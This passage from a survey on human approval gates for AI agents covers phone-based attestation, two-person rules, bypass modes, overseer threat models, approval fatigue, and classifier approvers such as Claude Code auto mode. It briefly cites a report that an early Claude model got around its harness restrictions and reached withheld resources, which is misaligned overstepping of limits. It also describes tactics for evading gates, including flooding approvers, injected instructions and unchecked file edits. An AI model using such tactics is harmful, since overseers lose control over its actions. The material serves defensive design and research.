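The classification comes mostly from manufacturers' documentation and applies to particular configurations. Security keys and authenticator apps can still prove who is logging in from a computer the owner trusts, which is what they were built to do.

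### Countersign

Hardware wallets and special security keys cost money, and people have to carry them. Countersign, the prototype by Breckenridge and colleagues, uses an ordinary Android phone or iPhone as the trusted device. At enrollment, the service uses attestation to check that the genuine app created the signing key and that the phone's secure hardware holds it. For each approval, the service sends the text of the action to the app, which displays it. The owner confirms with a fingerprint or face, the phone signs exactly the displayed text, and the service verifies the signature before it acts.

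The phone's operating system controls what the screen shows, so the service needs some assurance about the software. On Android, Google reports whether the phone runs an unmodified system with recent security updates, and whether the app matches the version in Google's store. Apple confirms that a genuine copy of the app is running on a genuine Apple device. The Android app also stops other apps from drawing over the request. iPhones never let one app draw over another.

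The fingerprint matters because agents increasingly run on phones too. Android's accessibility services let one app read the screen and tap buttons in another, and phone agents commonly use them. Such an agent could tap "approve", but it can't supply a fingerprint, because the sensor sends its reading to the secure hardware and not to the apps. The agent may still be able to read the request, but Theorem 7 doesn't require secrecy if the owner's answer can't be forged.

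The core of Countersign is only about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each phone app, so existing approval apps could plausibly add the missing checks. But the service has to support the checks too. Protecting files on the owner's own computer would first require setting up a local service that the agent can't reach and that controls access to those files.

### The limits of a phone's evidence

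Countersign's guarantees depend on Google and Apple, which hold the root keys and certify the phones. If their servers are down, no new device can enroll. A service also has to keep up with their changes. Bayton, a website about managing Android devices, reports that Google introduced a new attestation root in February 2026. From April 10, phones that receive their attestation keys over the internet used only the new root. A service that missed the change would presumably reject genuine phones, which is safe but leaves their owners unable to approve anything.

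Attestation also ages. The certificate records the phone's condition when it created the key, and it stays valid if someone takes over the operating system a month later. The remaining exposure differs between the two systems:

| | Android | iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the operating system is intact | Google's report, renewed for each approval | None |
| Evidence that each signature needs a fingerprint or face | The secure hardware attests to it | The app vouches for it |
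| How old the evidence can be | Since the phone last started | Since enrollment |

Android checks its system software when the phone starts, so renewing Google's report doesn't reveal a later takeover until the phone restarts. A service could reduce this exposure by refusing approvals from phones that haven't restarted in the past week, but Countersign doesn't.

The iPhone's gaps come from Apple's attestation service, which doesn't reveal whether the owner has removed the system's restrictions ("jailbroken" the phone). The keys it attests to also can't require a face or fingerprint, so Countersign creates a second key that does and has the attested key sign it. This works as long as the app behaves correctly, which is uncertain on a jailbroken phone.

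Countersign has no procedure yet for a lost phone. Since the owner can't have a copy of the key, recovery has to resemble a new enrollment, with equally strong checks. Many commercial apps instead fall back on text messages or exportable codes, which let an agent bypass the phone if it can trigger the fallback.

### Android Protected Confirmation

Android once had a feature that would have removed much of this dependence on the operating system. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes a prompt that runs in the trusted execution environment, a part of the phone's processor isolated from Android. The prompt was meant to stay secure even if an attacker had taken over Android's kernel, the core of the operating system.

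According to Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt*, an app first created a special signing key and sent the service its attestation. For each approval, the service supplied a random number and the isolated prompt displayed the text. If the owner agreed, the prompt returned a record containing the displayed text and the random number, and the app signed this record with the special key. The service then compared the text in the record with the expected text. The hardware therefore had a record of what had been on the screen, whereas in Countersign it registers only that a fingerprint matched.

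Android's developers have deprecated the feature, meaning they discourage its use and may remove it. According to OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of the note in Android's source code, few app developers used the feature, and it was expensive because each manufacturer had to maintain screen-drawing code for its own devices inside the isolated environment. The note describes the alternatives, such as keys that require a fingerprint, as less secure but more widespread.

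The decision makes sense for a feature that hardly anyone used. The prompt also might not work while an accessibility service was running, which could have shut out owners who rely on a screen reader. But Google made the decision before personal agents gave ordinary users a reason to want such a prompt. Breckenridge and colleagues urge both Google and Apple to provide one, and want Apple to make the fingerprint requirement attestable.

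### The test in which a phone made no difference

Kodathala and colleagues found that a second device added nothing in their tests. Their gateway, ASU, shows its trusted card on the owner's phone. They compared it with a version that showed the same card on the agent's own machine, without a phone or a signature. The two designs gave the same results in 137 of 140 combinations of attack scenario and simulated approver, and in every comparison on the AgentDojo benchmark. The three exceptions all involved advance approval of similar actions, which the version without a phone didn't offer.

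The tests could hardly have come out differently, because the simulated agent lied, repeated requests and swapped arguments but never interfered with the machine's display. The card works as well on a laptop as on a phone, as long as nobody can alter it or answer in the owner's place. The researchers acknowledge this, and they didn't study whether people notice more on a separate device.

The negative result is therefore compatible with Theorem 4, which applies once the agent controls the machine. How much protection a phone adds depends on how likely the agent is to gain that control, which neither group measured. The wallet experiment doesn't settle the question, because its agents read a mailbox they had permission to use, and no run included a phone. There is some reason for concern, because according to Anthropic's account, cited by Breckenridge and colleagues, early versions of its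 model Claude Mythos Preview repeatedly got around the restrictions of the program running them and in some cases reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

Kodathala and colleagues consider a second device justified when the agent's machine may be compromised, or when someone else will have to verify the approval later. That seems sensible. A coding agent in a well-configured sandbox, with a permission prompt that runs outside it, may not need a phone for every command. The case for a phone is much stronger with a personal agent such as OpenClaw, which has system-level access and its owner's payment accounts. The phone should then have its own secure connection to the service, and the owner shouldn't install the same agent on it.

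## Insiders and the settings that turn a gate off

An agent that has no access to its owner's phone can still act without approval if somebody changes the rule about when it has to ask. The person who changes the rule is often authorized to do so. Administrators raise limits, replace approvers and suspend checks during repairs, and a gate that didn't allow these changes would be useless.

Suppose a company's agent needs approval for payments above $100. An attacker who breaks the gate will probably leave a payment with no matching approval. But if an administrator raises the limit to $10,000 at noon and lowers it again at one o'clock, payments of up to $10,000 made in that hour will look normal in the payment log, because they didn't need approval at the time. Only a history of the settings would reveal the change, and the administrator may be able to edit that as well.

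Staff can create such a gap without bad intentions. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a Russian nuclear institute where staff leaving the vault had to walk through two radiation monitors, one American and one Russian. On Thursdays, a neighboring building released enough radiation to set off the American monitor, so the staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. All the insiders knew this, including any who might have been planning a theft. Searching people by hand on Thursdays could have restored a full check.

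### The Minuteman codes

The best-known dispute over a gate's settings concerns Minuteman, an American nuclear missile that crews launch from underground control centers. The missiles had electronic locks, similar in purpose to the PALs on nuclear bombs, and would not accept a launch command until the crew entered a code.

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, had set the unlock code to eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. Crews following the launch checklist had to make sure that nobody had dialed in any other digit. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, believed he had put working locks on the missiles. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

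The Air Force denied the story in a document for Congress, which Blair dates to 2014. Blair (2015) quotes the document as stating that eight zeros were never the code for unlocking or launching Minuteman. Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020) includes more of the reply, which says that crews must first unlock the missile, and then two separate control centers must command the launch, using codes that the centers don't store.

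Blair answered with the military's own documents:

| Document | What it contains, according to Blair |
|---|---|
| Launch manual, June 1973 | The code switches normally stand at 00000000, and the launch checklist has no step for entering another code |
| SAC's official history for 1977 | A program to remove the "launch enable code" from the control centers and send it with the launch order instead |
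| Launch manual, March 1978 | A new step in the checklist: enter the unlock code |

The Air Force could argue that the zeros were only a resting position and not a code. But if the checklist never told the crew to enter anything else, the panel sent whatever the switches already showed. SAC's history also places a code inside the control centers until 1977, whatever its digits were. Blair is a party to the dispute and chose the passages, but he cites them by date and page. The Air Force's description fits the arrangement after 1977, so the published evidence favors Blair on the main point: before then, crews already had everything they needed to unlock their missiles. (A Columbia University page on PALs also gives the code as eight zeros, but it apparently relies on Blair, so it isn't a second witness.)

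If Blair is right, SAC followed the instruction to have locks but made them useless. It worried that a lock might block a valid order in wartime, and because it controlled the combination, it could defeat the locks without breaking them. An official who asked whether the missiles had locks would have been told, truthfully, that they did. The arrangement failed the fifth requirement, that nobody can change the settings unnoticed. The 1977 fix was to keep the code outside the control center until an order arrived.

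If the Air Force is right, SAC put control ahead of readiness by accepting that its missiles would stay locked whenever a code failed to arrive. That would have been somewhat unusual for SAC. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist quoted by Commonplace Facts, agrees with Blair that SAC generally resisted technical safeguards because they might make the weapons harder to use in a war. His comment makes Blair's account more plausible but doesn't settle what the code was.

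According to SAC's history, as Blair quotes it in 2015, the repair was meant to prevent an unauthorized launch while one of the two crew members slept. SAC wanted fewer crews, and it offered the remaining, overworked crews naps on duty. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the two-person rule. His 2004 column could suggest a different reason for the repair, because it mentions his own warnings about terrorists just before it reports the change.

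### What a second person can stop

The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present for a sensitive task, so that no one can do it alone. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out a strict version for work on nuclear weapons. Each team member must know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong or unauthorized act promptly. Giving one person alone the opportunity to tamper with a weapon violates the rule, even if no tampering occurs. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and guards who control the entrance can't form one with the people inside.

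The two-person rule works well against a single insider and against honest mistakes, as long as the second person understands the work. It is much less effective against two people acting together. Insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. In a survey of nuclear security experts, however, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, and none gave that rating to a group of insiders.

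A two-person rule can fail even when neither person is a criminal. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia, describes how robbers took £26.5 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004. They took relatives of two bank officials hostage, and the officials, who both had keys to the vault, let the robbers in after the other staff had gone home. Prosecutors later charged one of the officials with taking part, and a court acquitted him. Two keyholders opened the vault, as the bank's rule required, but neither was free to refuse. If the bank had required a third keyholder in another city, the robbers would have had to find a third family.

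The rule can also fail because one person leaves the job to the other. Safe deposit boxes needed one key from the company and one from the customer. Pedersen quotes a 1904 complaint from a bankers' committee that attendants were often "handling both keys", sometimes with the customer out of sight. The committee blamed politeness on one side and laziness on the other.

A second approver adds less protection if they sometimes copy the first. Suppose each approver misses a bad request one time in 20. If they judge independently, both miss it one time in 400. If the second copies the first approver's answer half the time and judges independently otherwise, both miss it about one time in 38. Hiding the first answer until the second person has given theirs removes the easiest way to copy, but it doesn't remove the pressure to agree with a boss.

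### Any k of n keyholders

Two named people may both be ill when someone needs their approval. A more flexible rule appoints *n* keyholders and requires any *k* of them to approve.

A Minuteman launch takes votes from two separate crews, and both members of a crew must turn switches together to cast one vote, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) reports that ten people control a squadron of 50 missiles. Those ten people make up five crews, and votes from any two crews are enough for a launch.

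If a system requires *k* of *n* keyholders to act, it takes *k* of them to misuse it and *n* − *k* + 1 to block it. Under a two-of-five rule, two crews could launch if they had the codes, and four would have to refuse or disappear to prevent a legitimate launch. A four-of-five rule would reverse those numbers. Wiese presents the current arrangement as serving both aims, since one crew can't launch alone and other crews can override one that tries to block an authorized launch. Still, two out of five favors readiness to launch over protection against misuse. An aircraft can also launch the missiles if the crews are compromised, so the crew count doesn't cover every way to launch.

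In software, the enforcement point stores *n* public keys and the number *k*. It releases an action only after receiving valid signatures over the same digest from *k* different keys. The keys have to belong to different people, because one person with two keys can approve twice. The signers also need separate ways to view the request, or they may all approve the same false description, as Bybit's signers did.

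The list of keys and the value of *k* are settings too. If one administrator can add keys, they can add enough of their own to reach *k*. Changes to the list should therefore need at least *k* signatures, preferably with a delay during which any keyholder can object.

Splitting one secret among several people gives weaker protection than separate signatures. Some early PALs had combination locks designed so that two people could each know half the code, according to the Columbia University page. But once the halves come together, anyone who sees the whole code can use it alone until somebody changes it. With separate signatures, each keyholder's key stays private after every approval. (Some newer cryptographic schemes also let several people produce one signature without ever assembling the key.)

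### The European rule for biometric identification

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A second officer who only countersigns the first one's conclusion hasn't separately verified the match.

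The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Agencies in these areas are among the most likely users of such systems, so how far the rule applies in practice depends a good deal on national legislation. The Act also doesn't specify how to enforce the two confirmations. Unlike a form with two signature boxes, a system that withholds the match from the case file until two people have confirmed it would be a gate.

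The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the date for this category of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The National Law Review reports the change, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms it on its page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

### Modes that skip approval

Makers of coding agents include settings that turn off human approval. Claude Code has a mode called `bypassPermissions`, which skips the permission prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments such as containers. Codex has an option that turns off both the approvals and the sandbox, and OpenAI put the word "dangerously" in its name. Codex can also skip approvals while keeping the sandbox on, which is much safer.

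Modes that turn off approval have legitimate uses. A programmer may want an agent to work through the night on a disposable machine with nothing worth stealing. The same mode becomes dangerous when the programmer uses it out of habit on a laptop that holds customer data. No break-in occurs, and the session's log looks like the log of any other session in that mode.

Both vendors let a company forbid the modes. Anthropic calls its mechanism managed settings, and OpenAI calls its rules requirements. They override whatever the user or the project specifies. How well such a ban holds depends on where the agent's program looks for it:

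| Where the setting is stored | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|
| An option given when the agent starts | Whoever starts the agent |
| A file in the user's home folder | The user, and programs running under the user's account |
| A file in the project folder | Anyone who can edit the project |
| A file in a protected system folder | An administrator of the computer |
| The vendor's servers | An administrator of the company's account |

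The agent usually runs under the user's account, so it can reach the second and third locations unless a sandbox or a protected path blocks it. The last two locations separate the person who does the work from the person who sets the rules. That separation disappears if programmers have administrator rights on their own laptops, as many do.

A ban also covers only the program that reads it. An employee can install another agent or run the same one on a private computer. For actions that matter to the company, such as publishing software or paying invoices, the approval check therefore belongs on the service that carries out the action, where an employee's choice of program makes no difference. (An employee who hands approvals to the agent is a separate problem, which calls for keys that nobody can copy.)

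### A threat model for overseers

An attacker can target the people who oversee AI systems through their logins, software, managers or families. Ditz and colleagues examined human oversight as they would a computer system, using threat modeling, a standard way to list what needs protection and how someone could attack it.

They list two concrete assets, the overseers' credentials and the data about users. Seven abstract ones follow. Three come from ordinary computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other four are the overseer's knowledge, power to intervene, self-control and intentions. They then apply STRIDE, an established set of six threat classes:

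| Threat class | Example in an oversight system |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Somebody steals an overseer's login, or an AI agent obtains it through badly secured tools |
| Tampering | Planted instructions or poisoned training data change the AI system, so the overseer's understanding of it is wrong |
| Repudiation | A bribed overseer, or the AI system, does something forbidden and alters the log to hide it |
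| Information disclosure | Somebody reads the traffic between the AI system and its overseers |
| Denial of service | A flood of network traffic keeps the overseers from intervening |
| Elevation of privilege | The AI system gains rights as high as the overseers' and overrides them |

Including the overseer's mind among the assets to protect is useful because a scan for software flaws will not detect bribery, which damages the overseer's intentions, or coercion, which damages their self-control.

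The six proposed countermeasures are more conventional: intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency about the system's components, training for overseers, and red teaming, in which a friendly team attacks the system to find its weaknesses. The training covers bribery and coercion and comes with a safe channel for reporting them. Ditz and colleagues call these six a minimum set and did not test them on a working system.

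Two gaps matter for an approval gate. The repudiation threats depend on someone being able to change the log, but none of the six measures is a tamper-resistant log. The model also gives managers their own access to the oversight system, with higher privileges than the overseers have, but its threat classes concentrate on outsiders, overseers and the AI system. If Blair is right, higher-ranking insiders were responsible for the zeros on the Minuteman panels.

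### Logs that reveal a change

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones. It can keep a record of an administrator turning off a gate, which deters people who don't want to have to explain the change, but it can't stop them from making it.

A common construction links the entries with digests. Each entry gets a digest computed from its own text and the digest before it:

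*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

If the administrator deletes the noon change to the payment limit, every later digest stops matching. But someone who controls the whole log could recompute those digests or delete the most recent entries. The log therefore needs a witness, a separate system run by other people that receives the latest digest every few minutes. The administrator then can't rewrite entries older than the last digest sent without causing a mismatch.

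The log must also record every change to the approvers, the rules and the software that enforces them. Recording only approvals and actions isn't enough, because a gate that is off produces no approvals. An alert should go out when the gate stops reporting, since somebody may have removed it.

Such alerts have to reach someone other than the person who made the change. Bunn and Sagan recount that Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, could search the FBI's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. An administrator who receives the alerts about administrators can likewise see whether their own changes have been flagged.

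The Air Force applies a similar idea to physical switches. Staff put numbered or marked seals on them, so that a broken seal reveals any use. The people who store the seals can't install them, and only a two-person team may install or verify one. Bunn and Sagan warn that in a study of 120 types of seal, the usual inspections would have missed tampering with every type.

Detection is also of little use unless someone responds to the alarm. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences at Y-12, an American site that stores bomb-grade uranium. They set off several detectors, but the guards had apparently grown tired of checking alarms. A new system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months.

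### Emergency overrides

Sometimes the approver is unreachable and waiting is dangerous. A hospital's agent may need a locked patient record at night, or an engineer may have to stop a faulty update while the only approver is on a plane.

People may depart from the Air Force's two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens someone's safety or a weapon's security, but they must report the departure at once. War plan exercises don't count as emergencies, which is sensible because staff who used the exception in every drill would soon treat it as the normal procedure.

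After an override, there must also be a way to restore the gate. Blair and colleagues describe a president who orders a limited nuclear strike. Fearing a loss of communications, the president might also release a code that unlocks all the missiles, so that commanders can respond to whatever comes next. If the fighting then pauses, the code keeps working until the military replaces it. That often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines can take days or weeks to return to port. During that time, crews could launch without a new decision by the president, because the approval is not tied to a specific strike and does not expire. Blair and colleagues doubt that any design can offer both full flexibility and full control, and they recommend relying less on limited strikes.

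Most software can do better, because revoking a credential takes seconds. A company can keep an emergency account that alerts several people as soon as it is used, works only for the systems involved, and expires after an hour. Someone who didn't use the account then reviews what happened. Extending access beyond the hour should require a new authorization, as with a maintenance bypass in a plant.

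Leaving out the override often doesn't make a gate stricter, because people who expect the gate to fail them at a bad moment set up workarounds beforehand, such as a shared password, a colleague's spare key or an approval limit too high for anyone to reach. By Blair's account, SAC's zeros were one of these workarounds. They guarded against the rare case in which a valid order might arrive without a usable code, but left the missiles without a working lock the rest of the time.

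## Approval fatigue and automated approvers

An approver who has approved two hundred harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it, so an approval step can lose its human review even if nobody changes its settings. The approver may also eventually set the software to proceed without approval.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

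Anthropic points out that users reject only 3% of Claude's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents. The low rejection rate for prompts doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 prompts if those 97 were for harmless commands. The gap between the two rates doesn't prove it either, because people also reject safe plans when they want better ones.

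A better test is to show people a dangerous prompt and see whether they refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered.) Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

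The drop fits habituation, the tendency to stop noticing something that keeps recurring. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, so fast clickers may account for some of the drop. The testers were also working on someone else's project and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. Still, even users who caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers would miss more than half of them.

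People who review code written by AI agents show a similar but slower change. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews over seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the reviewers' earlier period to 36.8% in their later one, and comments per review fell by 22% as reviewers gained experience. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. The researchers could not rule this out because they had no measure of code quality.

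Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review an agent's actions more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code. Developers who had heard of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve this way than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code approved destructive commands unread less often. The sample isn't representative, and the answers are the developers' own estimates.

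### From saying yes to not being asked

Many users go on to turn off approval prompts. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips approvals.

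Automatic approval becomes more common with experience. The Decoder reports from an Anthropic study of February 2026 that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns instead of 5%. They seem to have switched from approving actions beforehand to supervising the agent as it works, which helps only if they are watching and the action is slow enough to stop. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the increase may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences, according to the study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

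*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because they may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. If a vendor's system stopped asking about any action the user had allowed 50 times, it could give standing permission to actions the user had approved without paying attention.

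### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode hands the decision to a classifier, in this case a language model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that from version 2.1.283 it is the built-in starting mode on every plan. Anthropic describes the steps:

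1. Actions on a fixed safe list, such as reading files, run at once. So do actions under the user's narrow allow rules, but auto mode sets aside broad ones, such as a rule for all Python programs.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
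4. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.
5. A blocked action returns to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive tool output, where an attacker could plant instructions, or the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval. Trusted rendering keeps the agent's words from a human approver for the same reason.

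Strictly speaking, auto mode isn't an approval gate, because nobody approves the actions that pass, and the user's earlier messages are treated as approval instead. *Ajar* (2026) reports that in one check, auto mode allowed every call when the instruction came from the user's input. This fits the design, but it means that only the user should be able to write to the user's channel.

### Why the published error rates differ

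Anthropic published its first error rates in March 2026. The first independent evaluation followed in April, from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. The results look hard to reconcile:

| Test material | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 tool calls by its own staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% | Not measured |
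| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues: 253 actions under ambiguous instructions | 81.0% | Not comparable |
| Ji and colleagues: the 160 of these that the classifier saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Most of the difference comes from the test cases, and Ji and colleagues also attribute the gap to the different workload. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the exact targets or the level of risk are not. Such requests are presumably much rarer in ordinary work, so the 81.0% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in daily use. But Anthropic's 17% is imprecise, because with 52 cases the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9% and 30%.

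A second reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. In these tests, project files recorded the state of the system, so editing one could have the same effect as running a command. The gate therefore failed the requirement that every route to the action pass through it. Sending edits of such files to the classifier would close this route but slow auto mode down somewhat.

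The 70.3% figure reflects the classifier's judgment. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up some work hasn't necessarily agreed to erase the work's history. Such approvals lack binding to a specific action, which is hard to establish from a loosely worded chat message. Asking the user to confirm the exact action would fix this. Ji and colleagues suggest something similar for risky actions, since auto mode tended to block authorized ones when the stakes were high.

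Anthropic could have missed fewer real cases by using only the first stage of its automated approver, but it would have blocked more ordinary calls. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases and blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage reduced wrongful blocks from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 ordinary calls, but raised the share of real cases missed to 17%.

### Later tests

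Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, so neither set of figures describes the current product. In the August test, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and the earlier version had failed on ambiguous ones.

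Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on auto mode and shared some of them with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, auto mode now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it ran in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks even with approvals turned off.

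In *Shall We Approve?*, an independent comparison from October, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a classifier sees only the text of a command, but the same build command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command without network access and records what it does. A language model compares these effects with the user's request, and Caper then keeps the result or restores the snapshot.

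On a public benchmark, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems, including auto mode. On a second benchmark, in which the harm is inside a tool that the command starts, the rates were 7.8% with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks. The researchers built the second benchmark themselves, around the weakness that Caper addresses. They also ran auto mode with a substitute model as its classifier, so the ranges don't measure Anthropic's product. A trial run also works only for actions that software can undo, which rules out sending an email.

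### Fifteen models as approvers

The source of the description matters to a model at least as much as to a person. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models from nine vendors to judge 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, once from the agent's description and once from their trusted card:

| | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0 | 0.16 |

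Every model caught more attacks from the card than from the description. The highest detection rate from the description was 52%, and the lowest from the card was 90%. Some attacks were impossible to identify from the description because a harmless request had exactly the same one.

The 0.16 rate of refusing harmless requests comes mostly from a flaw in the test material. The researchers used placeholder text instead of real content in the bodies of messages and files. The card displayed this text, and the models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report. They gave this reason for 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless requests, and without those 88 the rate would be 0.02. The flaw can't explain the attacks the models caught, because the card would still score 0.92 if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

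Leaving the agent's explanation on the card made almost no difference to these models, but it made the card useless for the simulated person who trusts whatever the agent writes. These results come from small, hand-made examples, and an attacker who knew which model was judging could look for attacks it misses.

### Asking until someone says yes

A compromised agent can also exploit fatigue by flooding the approver with requests. ASU, the gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues, allows one open request per session and six calls a minute, merges identical requests, and locks the agent out after three denials. The agent runtimes in their audit lacked these limits. Against a simulated human who sometimes overlooks details, the limits reduced the success rate of flooding from 100% to between 45% and 60%.

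Simple arithmetic shows why limits help so little. If an approver wrongly accepts a bad request with probability *p*, and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An approver who misses one bad request in five has about a 49% chance of approving at least one of three such requests. Locking the agent out after the first denial would keep that chance at 20%, but correctly refusing a single honest mistake would then stop the agent's work. That seems acceptable for payments. The simulated human's error rates are assumptions, so the exact success rates mean little.

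Auto mode lets an agent make more attempts before involving the user, up to 20 blocked actions in a session. Anthropic tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. That instruction should restrain an overeager agent more than a hijacked one.

### Choosing what to ask about

Fewer prompts leave more attention for each, but an action that the rules allow without asking gets no protection from the gate. Kodathala and colleagues simulated ten-task sessions in which every prompt makes the next approval more likely:

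| What needs approval | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 |
| Everything | 0.35 |
| Only amounts and new payees | 0.31 |

In the last row, 0.25 of the 0.31 came from actions that no longer triggered a prompt, and the other 0.06 came from attacks that got past one. The selective rule therefore made the prompts far more effective, but most of the remaining risk was in actions they no longer covered. The ranking of the three rules changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation doesn't show which is best. Weng's list of trusted tools involved the same trade-off between showing pointless prompts and letting actions through without one.

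Approval rules also need to track running totals. In the same tests, a large payment split into small ones always went through when the gateway checked only each amount, and never did when the gateway required approval for any payment that took the ten-minute total over a limit.

The safest way to remove an approval prompt is to make the action harmless. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that a sandbox reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. "Always allow" rules also reduce prompts, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that they silently widen what the system trusts. The remaining prompts can then be reserved for actions people want to hear about. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

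### Whether to let a model decide

The case for having a model approve routine commands is strong. Auto mode caught 800 planted commands that the testers approved and missed only six that they caught. Asking the testers about every command as well would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode's catch rate also stayed flat however long the session ran.

But the testers were a low standard for comparison. No published test compares auto mode with a person who receives three prompts a day, each with an accurate card. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. When a model approves a payment, no person has agreed to it. A model's mistakes are also less independent than people's, because the same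 classifier serves every user, so a blind spot affects them all.

A wrong approval can also do more harm than a wrong refusal. If a model wrongly refuses a $5,000 payment, the owner loses some time, but if it wrongly approves one, the owner may lose the money. A model can safely have the power to refuse actions like this, as long as only the owner can approve them.

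## Layered gates and a comparison of the designs

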